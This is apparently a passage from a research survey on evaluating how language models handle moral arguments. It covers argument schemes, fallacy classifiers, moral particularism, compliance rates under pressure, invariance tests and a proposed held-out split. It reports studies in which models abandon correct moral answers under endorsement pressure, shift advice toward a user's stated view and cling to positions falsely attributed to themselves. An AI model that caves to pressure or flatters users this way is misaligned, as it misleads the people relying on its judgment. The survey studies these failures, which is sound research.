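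The inventory leaves out some schemes because they already contain a moral consideration. In the argument from distress in Walton's catalogue, for instance, someone's suffering is the reason to help them. A writer can't pair this scheme with desert or honesty and still have the same scheme.

Some of these twelve components overlap. In the invented case of the manager and the football match, the argument that it would be unfair to refuse the second employee counted as an analogy. Now that the inventory includes precedent, an annotator could reasonably choose either label. One workable rule is to call an argument a precedent only if the earlier decision is supposed to bind the decision-maker, and an analogy if an imaginary case would have served equally well. By that rule, the football match argument is a precedent. Fairness and desert also overlap, because many people think it fair that everyone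 gets what they have earned.

### When a component is usable

A component is usable if annotators agree on where it occurs, a writer can vary it alone, and it keeps its meaning across contexts. The argument from distress fails the second condition because nobody can vary its scheme and its consideration separately. A developer can test the third condition by having annotators label a component in arguments with different topics and schemes. If they agree on "harm" in medical analogies but not in slippery slope arguments about business, the label covers more than one thing.

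Researchers have long struggled to agree on schemes. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reviews several early attempts. In one, Walton found that 37.1% of a collection of political arguments fitted none of the fourteen schemes he had chosen. Two other groups had to add new schemes to fit their data, and one of them found the existing schemes ambiguous and hard to apply.

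*Evaluation of LLM Reasoning via Argument Schemes* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, 2024) reconciles two existing catalogues of argument schemes for use in ethical debates, merging some schemes and creating new ones. In related work in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), annotators labelled moral debates from the website Kialo, on questions such as whether abortion should be legal. They followed a series of either-or choices that ends in one of Walton's schemes. The most prominent schemes included consequences, analogy, example, values and expert opinion. Precedent, slippery slope, commitment and exceptional case were not among them, so a developer would probably have to write many arguments for those four schemes instead of collecting them.

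Texts from natural debates don't always contain exactly one scheme either. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) uses transcripts of the 2016 US election debates and of *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme, with labels for the 18 most frequent schemes. Only 117 of the 370 contributions contain at least one labelled argument. Of the 189 debate contributions that Favero and colleagues used, 62.4% had a single scheme, and some had as many as six.

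Moral considerations may be even harder to label, because speakers often leave them unstated. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) gives the example of a tweet whose author wants someone in jail for imposing a vaccine mandate. The argument depends on the unstated premise that the mandate was morally wrong. An annotator has to supply that premise and then guess whether the objection is about harm, autonomy or both. The paper's annotators labelled 1,482 tweets for whether they contained an argument with an unstated part. Their agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. This figure doesn't measure agreement on schemes or considerations, but it is a good reason to make every argument in a test state its moral consideration explicitly.

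Language models label argument schemes fairly well when the examples are clean. Singh and colleagues gave three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B) machine-written arguments, each built on one of eight schemes, and asked them to name the fallacy, if any. The models chose the label matching the argument's scheme in roughly 70 to 87% of cases. The arguments were meant to be valid, so calling them fallacious was mostly wrong, but the labels show that the models recognized the schemes. Models would probably do worse on real debates, because the generator had instructions to use exactly one scheme and make it recognizable.

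### Good and bad arguments of the same scheme

Even a perfect scheme label would not show whether an argument is good. The argument about the dog in the hot car is a sound analogy about harm, because a dog and a child both overheat, neither can get out, and overheating is what makes leaving the child cruel. Another argument might say, "Leaving a dog at home for an hour is cruel, because it is like leaving a toddler at home for an hour, which is cruel." This is also an analogy about harm, and it compares the same kinds of creature, but it fails because a toddler alone at home is in danger of accidents that most adult dogs can avoid. Both arguments belong in the same cell, so telling them apart requires the critical question.

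If a cell contained only bad arguments, a model could score perfectly by rejecting all of them. Fallacy benchmarks have nearly the same defect (see the background section), and the classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on one of them wrongly flagged many valid arguments.

The study tested eight fallacies, including appeal to authority, hasty generalization and slippery slope. For each fallacious comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic and of similar length. The matched argument used the fallacy's scheme but answered its critical question. The control used one of the other seven schemes. DeepSeek V3, a model from another developer, then removed arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which left 655 matched arguments and 738 controls. Three people who didn't know the classifier's answers judged 72 of the matched arguments, including some from a second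 collection, and confirmed 67 as valid.

The classifier gave the original fallacy's label to the matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to the controls. Its errors on the unaltered benchmark were consistent with this result. When it mislabeled a fallacious comment, it chose "none" in 76.9% of cases and another fallacy in the rest. A small check on text by human writers also gave consistent results. The classifier flagged 7 of 13 valid arguments that used a fallacy's scheme and 21 of 110 that didn't.

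The three general-purpose models had more mixed results than the classifier. Singh and colleagues asked the models either to choose from a list of eight fallacies and "none", or to answer yes or no to whether the argument was fallacious.

| Detector | Flagged, ordinary valid comments (list) | Flagged, matched valid arguments (list) | Difference with the list | Difference with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
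| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 points | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 points | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 points | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 points | −25.6 points |

With the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments. Their extra false alarms therefore depended on the question, perhaps because an argument from expert opinion so easily fits "appeal to authority" on a list. The study makes a strong case that the benchmarks lack the examples needed to measure fallacy detection, but it offers much weaker evidence that chatbots can't tell good arguments from bad ones of the same scheme.

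A test of moral persuasion can avoid this problem by including both sound and unsound arguments in every cell, matched as closely as the two arguments about dogs. The model should also not have to choose its answer from a list of scheme or fallacy names.

### Schemes in models' own moral reasoning

Singh and colleagues examined how models judge other people's arguments. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used Walton's schemes to examine the arguments that models make themselves. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer and put each model through four steps:

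1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers record both the reasoning that precedes it and the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text. It chooses from thirteen schemes relevant to morality, or from about 45 others if none fits, and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
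4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the answers on whether the claims are believable, bear on the conclusion and give enough support for it. These criteria come from the philosopher Trudy Govier.

Seven of the nine models defended themselves well, failing at least one criterion in only 1 to 13% of their scored defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 54.8% and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%. The usual fault was too little support, and hardly any failures concerned relevance. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used more words like "might" and "perhaps". Scores varied little between schemes, which is encouraging for a test that mixes them, although several schemes occurred too rarely to say much about them.

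The models mostly used value-based practical reasoning, in which an act is right because it promotes some value. This scheme accounted for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Argument from consequences came next, with about 8% and 16%. Analogy was not among the eight schemes that occurred at least ten times. A developer who filled the six-by-six table with arguments that models produce unprompted would therefore leave many cells almost empty.

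The reasoning and the justification used the same scheme in 58 to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models often recast an argument when they present it. They may be right, but some of the apparent recasting is probably inconsistent labelling. Only one model assigned the scheme labels, and the study doesn't report how often a second labeller would have agreed. The two labels matched about 72% of the time on average, but unrelated labels with the same overall frequencies would match about half the time. The two most common schemes are also easy to confuse. For example, sparing the brother distress before his exam is both a good result and a way to promote his wellbeing.

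In the study, the two judges agreed on whether a defence failed 89.6% of the time. Only 18.2% of defences failed, so two judges guessing at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, whose defences failed about half the time, the judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The researchers settled the disagreements by hand.

### The objection from holism

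The inventory so far rests on the assumption that a component such as "harm" or "loyalty" can move from one argument to another. Moral particularism, a philosophical tradition, gives reasons to doubt this. Its leading defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles. His main argument, as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* summarizes it, is based on holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against the act.

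The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way. Loyalty works the same way. Being Tom's old friend is a reason to help him move house, but it is a reason for a member of a hiring panel to stay out of the decision when Tom applies for the job.

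Applied to withheld combinations, the objection runs as follows:

1. Any consideration that counts for an act in one case could count against it in another.
2. Therefore considerations make no fixed contribution that carries over from case to case.
3. A model can handle a withheld combination only by carrying over the contributions it learned from other combinations.
4. Therefore a model may fail on withheld combinations because there was nothing general to learn, and not because it lacks a skill.

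The premise about variation is plausible for loyalty, but philosophers disagree about how widely it applies. W. D. Ross thought that some kinds of act, such as showing gratitude, always have something in their favour, even if other duties outweigh it. Dancy calls this view atomism. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity discusses an intermediate position, weak particularism, which holds that some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

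The step from 1 to 2 is weaker than it looks. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some considerations do in fact count the same way in every case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A developer can check whether honesty changes direction anywhere in a particular set of 1,000 arguments.

Atomists say that a consideration makes the same contribution in every context, and holists deny it. Generalists, who defend moral principles, give a broader reply, that a consideration's contribution can vary with context and still follow a rule. For example, the rule might be that friendship counts in favour of helping someone except when one has to judge impartially between that person and others. A model could learn this rule from examples and apply it to a new case. In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend "generalism as a regulative ideal",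 roughly the view that moral thinking should aim for such principles even if nobody has a complete set.

The main question is whether the list of exceptions ever ends. Richard Holton defends "principled particularism", the view that some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, a model cannot learn a complete rule for loyalty from any training set. It could still learn one that works in most of the cases it will meet, so the dispute matters less for a test than for moral theory.

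A narrower reply rejects premise 3 without relying on principles. A model can carry over the ability to recognize a component and ask the right questions about it. In Tom's case, a useful question is what role the friend is acting in, and the answer differs between moving house and sitting on the panel. Holism would be a serious problem if the case for an act were simply the sum $\sum_i w_i$, because a model would then have to carry over the weight $w_i$ of each consideration. The test needs components that people can recognize in more than one argument. Holists already accept that there are such components, because a consideration can change direction between two cases only if it occurs in both.

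Even particularists have a reason to favour such a test. According to Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, a perfect moral judge would need far more than principles and the ability to apply them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that, for particularists, an act's moral status always depends on how its features combine in its context. If that is right, scores on familiar combinations reveal little about a model's moral judgment, so it should be tested on new ones.

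The objection still means that the developer has to do two things. People have to judge each argument on its merits, because nobody can work out the right reply from the argument's row and column alone. The training set also has to include examples where a consideration favours an act and examples where the same consideration counts against it. If friendship always favours the act in training, a model that gets Tom's job application wrong is only applying what it learned from the examples.

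### A word that changes meaning between premises

Sometimes the fault in an argument is not in any single component. Suppose an employee wants to apply for a promotion that her colleague Dana is also hoping for. A friend argues:

1. It is wrong to harm a colleague for your own gain.
2. If you apply and win, you harm Dana, because she would otherwise have got the job.
3. You would be applying for your own gain.
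4. So it is wrong to apply.

Each premise sounds plausible alone, and the conclusion seems to follow. But "harm" means one thing in premise 1 and another in premise 2. No single meaning makes both true:

| Meaning of "harm" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wronging someone, for example by spreading lies about them | Plausible | False: Dana has no right to win unopposed |
| Leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise be | False: it would forbid ordinary competition | True |

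Philosophers call this equivocation. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two meanings, $G$ for acting for one's own gain, $W$ for being wrong and $a$ for the application, the argument has the form

$$\forall x\,\big(H_1(x) \wedge G(x) \rightarrow W(x)\big), \qquad H_2(a) \wedge G(a), \qquad \text{so } W(a).$$

The conclusion would follow if $H_1$ and $H_2$ were the same, but they aren't.

A model that checks the premises one at a time could accept all three and then the conclusion. The label "harm" doesn't help, because an annotator would apply it to both premises. Favero and colleagues list a critical question that applies here, for the argument from verbal classification, which applies a general rule to a case because of what people call the case. The question is whether that classification is ambiguous or contested.

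Harm, as the inventory defines it, therefore fails the requirement that a component keep its meaning. The definition includes anyone who ends up worse off, but many arguments about harm only work if the person has also been wronged. A developer could split the component in two, or treat the shift in meaning as its own component, train the model on arguments in which "fair" or "free" shifts, and withhold those in which "harm" does. The model could then find the fault in the argument about Dana if it had learned to compare how each premise uses a word, but not if it had only learned to be suspicious of the word "fair".

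## What counts as responding well to a moral argument

A user asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who exaggerates his working hours, and the chatbot advises reporting him. The user might reply, "You're wrong, think again", or add that the colleague confessed to their manager this morning. Only the second reply gives the chatbot a reason to change its advice, because the manager already knows. A test of robustness to moral arguments therefore has to include both kinds of reply.

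### Never changing, always changing and changing selectively

In a hypothetical test, three models answer 100 moral questions whose answers nobody disputes, and each initially gets 50 right. Each model then receives a bad argument against each of its right answers and a good argument against each of its wrong ones. One model is stubborn and never changes its answers, one is compliant and always changes them, and one is selective and usually changes them only when the argument is good.

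| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Score on a resistance-only test | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Compliant | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Selective | 10% | 80% | 90% | 85% |

A resistance-only test uses only the bad arguments and counts how many right answers the model keeps. The stubborn model gets a perfect score, higher than the selective model's, even though it ignores every argument and ends with half its answers wrong.

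Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore measure both directions. The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons under misleading pressure. The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects under helpful pressure. Their ratio is

$$A = \frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the model follows helpful pressure more readily than misleading pressure. In the table, the selective model has a ratio of 8 and the compliant model has a ratio of 1. The stubborn model has no ratio because both its rates are zero.

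The ratio is hard to interpret without the two rates. In one of Kim and Flanigan's conditions, GPT-4o abandoned 6.4% of its correct factual answers and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones. That gives a high ratio of 3.26, but the model still kept almost four fifths of its errors. A model that abandoned 25% and corrected 80% would have nearly the same ratio but would change its answers almost four times as often.

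### Training for both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models in both directions at once. They used trivia questions, which have known answers, and generated the training data from conversations between two small models:

1. Both models answer a question independently.
2. They then discuss it for up to four turns. At each turn, one model writes several alternative replies. A persuading model argues from logic, emotion or credibility, while a model on the receiving end writes one reply under instructions to be accepting and another under instructions to be resistant.
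3. Each reply $y$ gets a score, $s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$. The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the replies $y'$ that directly follow it. A reply thus also earns points for leading to right answers later.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring of two alternative replies more likely. The researchers balance the examples, so that accepting is the better choice about as often as resisting.

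For comparison, other models were trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. The test conversations came from held-out trivia questions. In half of them, a model had to keep a right answer under pressure, and in the other half it had to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

| Training | Mistral 7B, keeps right answer | Mistral 7B, adopts right answer | Llama 3.1 70B, keeps right answer | Llama 3.1 70B, adopts right answer |
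|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training made Mistral much better at keeping right answers, but worse at accepting corrections by almost as much. It did not make the larger Llama model better at keeping right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training gave both models their best overall score.

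If the models had been judged on resistance alone, the resist-only model would have ranked first instead. In a separate test where an adversary argued for false claims, the untrained Llama model adopted the claim in 60.8% of cases, the balanced model in 22.7% and the resist-only model in 15.1%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a balanced model decides when to switch answers. They recorded the probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to its own answer and to the other model's answer. These probabilities alone predicted with 95.9% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect. The model had apparently learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible.

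Comparing the plausibility of two answers works well for trivia, because a model often finds the right answer plausible even when it failed to produce it. The method is less suitable for moral arguments, since a good one may support a conclusion that seemed implausible beforehand. A model that compares only the plausibility of the two conclusions could reject such an argument without weighing its premises. The method also cannot make a model selective about when it is persuaded if the model has no idea which answer is right.

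### Moral and factual questions under social pressure

Kim and Flanigan found that models were much less selective on moral questions than on factual ones. They tested nine models on 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers everyday morality, duties, justice and virtues, and 1,000 factual questions from two other benchmarks. Each question had two answer options and followed a note claiming that experts, or a majority of respondents, had chosen one of them. The notes came in three strengths and supported either the benchmark's answer or the other option. With three sets of instructions for the model, this made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in total.

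With the strongest notes and ordinary instructions, the ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter social pressure by its direction in factual matters but lose this ability in moral matters. Results for six of the nine models show why that conclusion may be too strong:

| Model | Initial accuracy, factual | Ratio, factual | Initial accuracy, moral | Ratio, moral |
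|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 |
| Mean of all nine | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 1.04 |

The first three models raise the factual average considerably. The median of the nine factual ratios is 1.32, and the study's two Qwen3 models scored below 1 even though they initially answered more than 70% of the factual questions correctly.

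The moral result has a larger problem, which is that the models' initial accuracy on moral questions averaged 50.3%, when guessing between two options gives 50%. Suppose a model first chooses option A and then reads that experts favour B. The note has the same wording whether the benchmark's answer is A or B, so the model can tell whether the note is misleading only from its own grasp of the question. A model whose answers match the benchmark no better than chance probably has very little such grasp. The benchmark's labels then divide similar situations almost at random into "misleading" and "helpful", and the model will change its answer about equally often in both groups. The ratio will be near 1 even if the model weighs pressure well on questions it understands.

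The two models that are least accurate on factual questions have factual ratios that are also close to 1, which supports this reading. A fair comparison of moral and factual judgment would need questions on which the models start out equally accurate.

Kim and Flanigan ran two relevant checks. Among answers given with high confidence, harmful compliance was still higher on moral questions (41.2%) than on factual ones (19.3%). On questions where at least seven of the nine models initially agreed, the moral ratio was still 0.94, compared with 1.77 for factual questions. These checks make it unlikely that hesitation or ambiguous questions explain the result, but they don't show that the models' answers reliably match the labels. By Kim and Flanigan's counts, answers to the high-agreement moral questions matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time, compared with about 78% for the factual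 ones.

Models that agree with each other but match the labels only half the time may share moral views that differ from the benchmark's. They may also share a habit, such as preferring one option letter, or the conversion of the questions to two options may have gone wrong. Kim and Flanigan treat the labels as a reference point, not as moral truth. Whichever explanation is right, the ratio of 1.04 is weak evidence that models are worse at recognizing good influence in moral matters.

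The notes also contained no arguments, only reports that people favoured an option. A model might follow such a note and still reject a bad argument, or ignore the note and be persuaded by the argument.

In the study, bare endorsement led models to abandon 37.1% of the moral answers that matched the benchmark and 36.8% of those that didn't. Telling models not to conform to outside consensus without evidence reduced harmful compliance on moral questions to 16.3%, but it also reduced beneficial compliance to 17.2%, so a resistance score based only on harmful compliance would be misleading. Asking models for one or two sentences of reasoning before they answered raised both rates to about 51%.

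### Selective by the wrong standard

A model can be selective and still respond badly if something other than the argument's quality determines when it changes its answer. Wang and Koch, whose results on the distance between views appear in the background section, ran two further experiments on this in their July 2026 study.

In one experiment, researchers presented a model with a position it had not chosen and attributed that position to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the position in 91% of cases when told it was its own previous answer, compared with 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. The five newer models in the study adopted their supposed previous answer in only 12 to 42% of cases, but still more often than the same answer from another AI.

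When Wang and Koch followed up with an argument for the model's original answer, seven of the eight models still kept the planted position in 26 to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%.

The other experiment placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, each of which argued for an assigned position. The two weakest of the seven models steadily lost confidence in their answer as opponents replaced supporters. The five stronger models mostly did not lose confidence until all three copies disagreed with them. Three of these five were more confident with one supporter and two opponents than with three supporters. Under unanimous opposition, the stronger models gave up their initial answer in 41.5% of cases and the weaker ones in 91.5%.

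Wang and Koch call these patterns inherited rather than rational, because closeness, ownership and headcount are not evidence. This seems right for ownership, since falsely telling a model that it made a claim earlier gives it no reason to believe the claim now. Headcount is more doubtful, because each added opponent also brought a new argument, and three arguments may reasonably persuade where one doesn't. The experiment would need opponents who repeat the same argument to separate the effect of headcount from the effect of more arguments.

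### Testing without correct verdicts

Many dilemmas have no agreed answer, so neither compliance rate can be calculated for them. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) test models without relying on an agreed answer. They change something that should make no difference and check whether the model's judgment changes. They compare this to arithmetic, where we can tell that someone who says 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5 has made a mistake, even if we don't know the right answer.

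They took 200 dilemmas in which two values conflict, half from everyday life and half about risky choices an AI system might face. Each came with one consideration for an action and one against. A simulated user described the dilemma, gave both considerations and asked what to do. The researchers varied four things:

- **Order.** The consideration for the action came first or second.
- **Duration.** The user gave both considerations in one message or spread them over two, with a reply from the model in between.
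- **The user's view.** The user said that they should do it, said that they should not, or expressed no view.
- **New considerations.** The user added nothing, an irrelevant remark about something like the weather, or a relevant new fact.

This produced 48,000 conversations, including versions in which the new remark was in capital letters, with four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each piece of advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched human ratings in 86% of cases, while the human raters matched each other in 94%.

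Depending on the model, reversing the order of the considerations switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13 to 22% of cases. Splitting the considerations across two messages instead of one switched it in 10 to 24%. Order mattered mostly when the considerations came in separate messages, and the later one then influenced the advice more.

The user's view had a smaller average effect. It moved the advice of GPT and both Gemini models toward the user by 0.04 to 0.13 points on the two-point scale, or 2 to 6.5%, and had no significant effect on Claude. Advice on some individual dilemmas moved much more, by up to 1.5 points. Another automated check found that when the user had stated a preference, the models' explanations contained more language that seemed designed to justify it, especially in the next reply.

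These figures probably include some chance variation. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, and although they used the least random setting, the models can still give different replies to identical input. They also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small shift may be enough to reverse the advice. A reversal shows that an irrelevant feature decided a close case, which is less serious than abandoning a firm and well-supported judgment.

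All four models ignored the irrelevant remarks, but the remarks were mild. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant negative text made other models more likely to choose actions that break moral rules. It also made most of them more likely to blame everyone in everyday conflicts. A model that passes the test when the remarks are small talk about the weather may therefore still fail when they are more upsetting.

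A model that always says "don't do it" would pass all these invariance tests, so relevant new facts are included to detect such a model. For example, after a model advises a user to expose a resort's unethical practices, the user might object that they have no internet and are leaving in two hours. In everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 points. Claude's advice moved less, and in the dilemmas about AI risk, new facts in favour of the action moved it by only 0.15 points on average. This could be stubbornness or proper caution about risky actions, and the test cannot distinguish the two because it has no standard for how much a new fact should count.

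### Consistency without better judgment

The training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, described in the background section, shows the limit of such tests. Reversals due to option order fell by more than half, to 6.6%, but sycophancy barely changed from about 45%, and accuracy on fables fell.

The trained model also accepted a doubtful framing from the user more often, in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%. The researchers suspect that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest available premise, usually the one in the user's message. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect without training. They reduced order reversals to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

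Passing one invariance test is poor evidence that a model will pass another. The sycophancy measure is a kind of invariance test, since it changes only the narrator and keeps the conflict the same. After training, the model's answers changed less often when the options were swapped, but almost as often as before when the narrator changed. Even the improvement with swapped options did not carry over to a different task. When the model judged which of two arguments was better, swapping the arguments reversed its choice in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

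Only the fables have a reference answer, so they are the only cases where the model's judgment can be checked for correctness. The fall of 3.1 points is fairly small, and the researchers trained the model only once per configuration. But in their two variant runs, the model also became more consistent without becoming less sycophantic, which makes a fluke less likely. They trained only one model of one size, and larger models may behave differently.

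### Labelling arguments when people disagree

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, 28 checked consistency, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. *Beyond Verdicts* objects to the usual comparison with reference answers, arguing that moral ground truth is an unattainable standard outside extreme cases because reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems.

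A test of persuasion can sometimes manage without a correct verdict. It needs to know whether an argument gives good reason to change a judgment, and people may agree on that while disagreeing about what to do. There are at least four ways to get such labels:

| Method | What people have to decide | What it assumes about moral truth |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | Which verdict is right | Some moral questions have an answer that hardly any reasonable person disputes |
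| Inserted flaws | Which of two versions of an argument is weaker | Some arguments are better than others, even if the verdict remains open |
| Expert panels | Whether an argument gives good reason to change | Some people judge moral arguments better than others, and their combined judgment is a good guide |
| Invariance tests | Which changes should make no difference | Some features, such as order, have no bearing on what is right; the verdict itself may have no correct answer |

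Clear cases let a developer use both compliance rates, but they supply few arguments that should change a model's answer. If a capable model already answers correctly that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, every argument against its answer is a bad one, and the test measures only resistance. The developer could start the model with a wrong answer, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did in half of their test conversations. However, Wang and Koch's results suggest that a model may keep a planted answer because of how that answer entered the conversation. A low beneficial compliance rate could then reflect this effect rather than a failure to understand the argument.

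Expert panels can cover harder cases, but experts disagree too. Three experts rated the quality of arguments in an existing collection, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report that the experts' agreement was between 0.43 and 0.55 on Kendall's $\tau$, the rank correlation from the section on benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two experts would agree on which of two arguments is better about 71 to 77% of the time.

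Combining their judgments creates a further problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of doing so give different results, and that a group's combined views can be inconsistent even if each member's are not. Suppose three experts assess an argument that a nurse should report a colleague, because he endangered a patient and only a report will stop him:

| | He endangered a patient | Only a report will stop him | She should report him |
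|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each expert is consistent, accepting the conclusion only if they accept both premises. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion. A model should therefore accept the argument if the developer takes a vote on the premises, but reject it if the vote is on the conclusion. Snoswell and colleagues recommend comparing a model with experts at each step of its reasoning, which would at least show where they disagree. A panel could also mark a range of acceptable replies instead of a single correct one.

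Invariance tests need the fewest moral assumptions, but somebody still has to decide what is irrelevant. Order seems irrelevant, although in a real conversation a person may save the most important point for last. Other cues are less clear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat a narrator's self-criticism as honest disclosure and his self-defense as suspect. A narrator's admission that he often behaves this way is arguably evidence about the conflict, and a test that requires the same verdict would penalize a model for reasonably changing its verdict in response.

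Inserting known flaws suits a test of persuasion best, because it compares a good argument with a bad one while keeping nearly everything else the same. No published test of moral persuasion appears to do this yet, so this example is invented. A chatbot has told a user to go away for the weekend. The user replies, "I'm looking after my neighbour's cat, and nobody else has a key. It would have nothing to eat for two days, so I should stay." The flawed version replaces "and nobody else has a key" with "and her sister is there to feed it". The cat would then be fed, so hunger is no longer a reason to stay.

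The user may still have to stay, perhaps because he promised to look after the cat himself. Two people who disagree about that promise can agree that the second version gives a worse reason than the first. The label therefore applies only to the argument, not to whether he has to stay.

The developer can score the pair by how far each version moves the model's advice toward the user's conclusion, on a scale like that of Tennant and colleagues:

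$$D = \text{shift after the sound version} - \text{shift after the flawed version}.$$

A selective model might move by 0.8 points after the sound version and 0.1 after the flawed one, which gives $D = 0.7$. A stubborn model moves by 0 both times and a compliant one by 0.8 both times, so $D = 0$ for both. Calculating $D$ doesn't require deciding exactly how much the cat's hunger should count, but it does require arguments that oppose the model's initial advice, because a model that already agrees completely can't move further toward the argument.

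Someone still has to judge whether the original argument is sound and whether the edit weakens it. The edits can also reveal which versions are flawed. If every flawed version mentions a helpful relative, a model can learn to reject any argument that mentions a relative. Some sound versions should therefore contain an equally noticeable edit that leaves the argument intact, such as "and her sister, who has the only other key, is abroad".

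## Building a split that withholds combinations of argument components

The inventory's six schemes and six considerations form a table with 36 cells. A developer can withhold six cells, exactly one in each row and column, and train a model on the other 30. Every scheme and every consideration still occurs in five training cells. Nobody appears to have built this split yet, so the sizes used here are invented, but the divergences and margins of error are calculated from them.

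### Filling the table

The inventory's six examples pair each scheme with a different consideration, so their cells can form the first withheld set, marked 1 in the table. The numbers 2 to 6 mark the withheld sets for five further training runs.

| | Autonomy | Harm | Fairness | Honesty | Loyalty | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Consequences | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
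| Precedent | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Slippery slope | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Commitment | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Exceptional case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

In run 1, the model trains on analogies about harm, fairness, honesty, loyalty and desert. It also trains on arguments about autonomy that use each of the other five schemes. But it never trains on an analogy about autonomy, such as the argument that parents shouldn't choose an adult son's career any more than they should choose his wife.

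The developer builds the split in five steps:

1. Write 150 arguments for each cell, 30 on each of five topics: family, work, medicine, school and the media. The whole table then has 5,400 arguments.
2. Make half of the arguments on each topic sound and half flawed. A sound argument gives good reason to change the judgment that the model starts with, and a flawed one doesn't.
3. Reserve 50 arguments in each cell for testing, ten per topic. If a sound argument and a flawed one form a matched pair, keep both on the same side.
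4. Train the model on the remaining 100 arguments from each of the 30 seen cells, which makes 3,000.
5. Test it on the 300 reserved arguments from the withheld cells and, separately, on the 1,500 from the seen cells.

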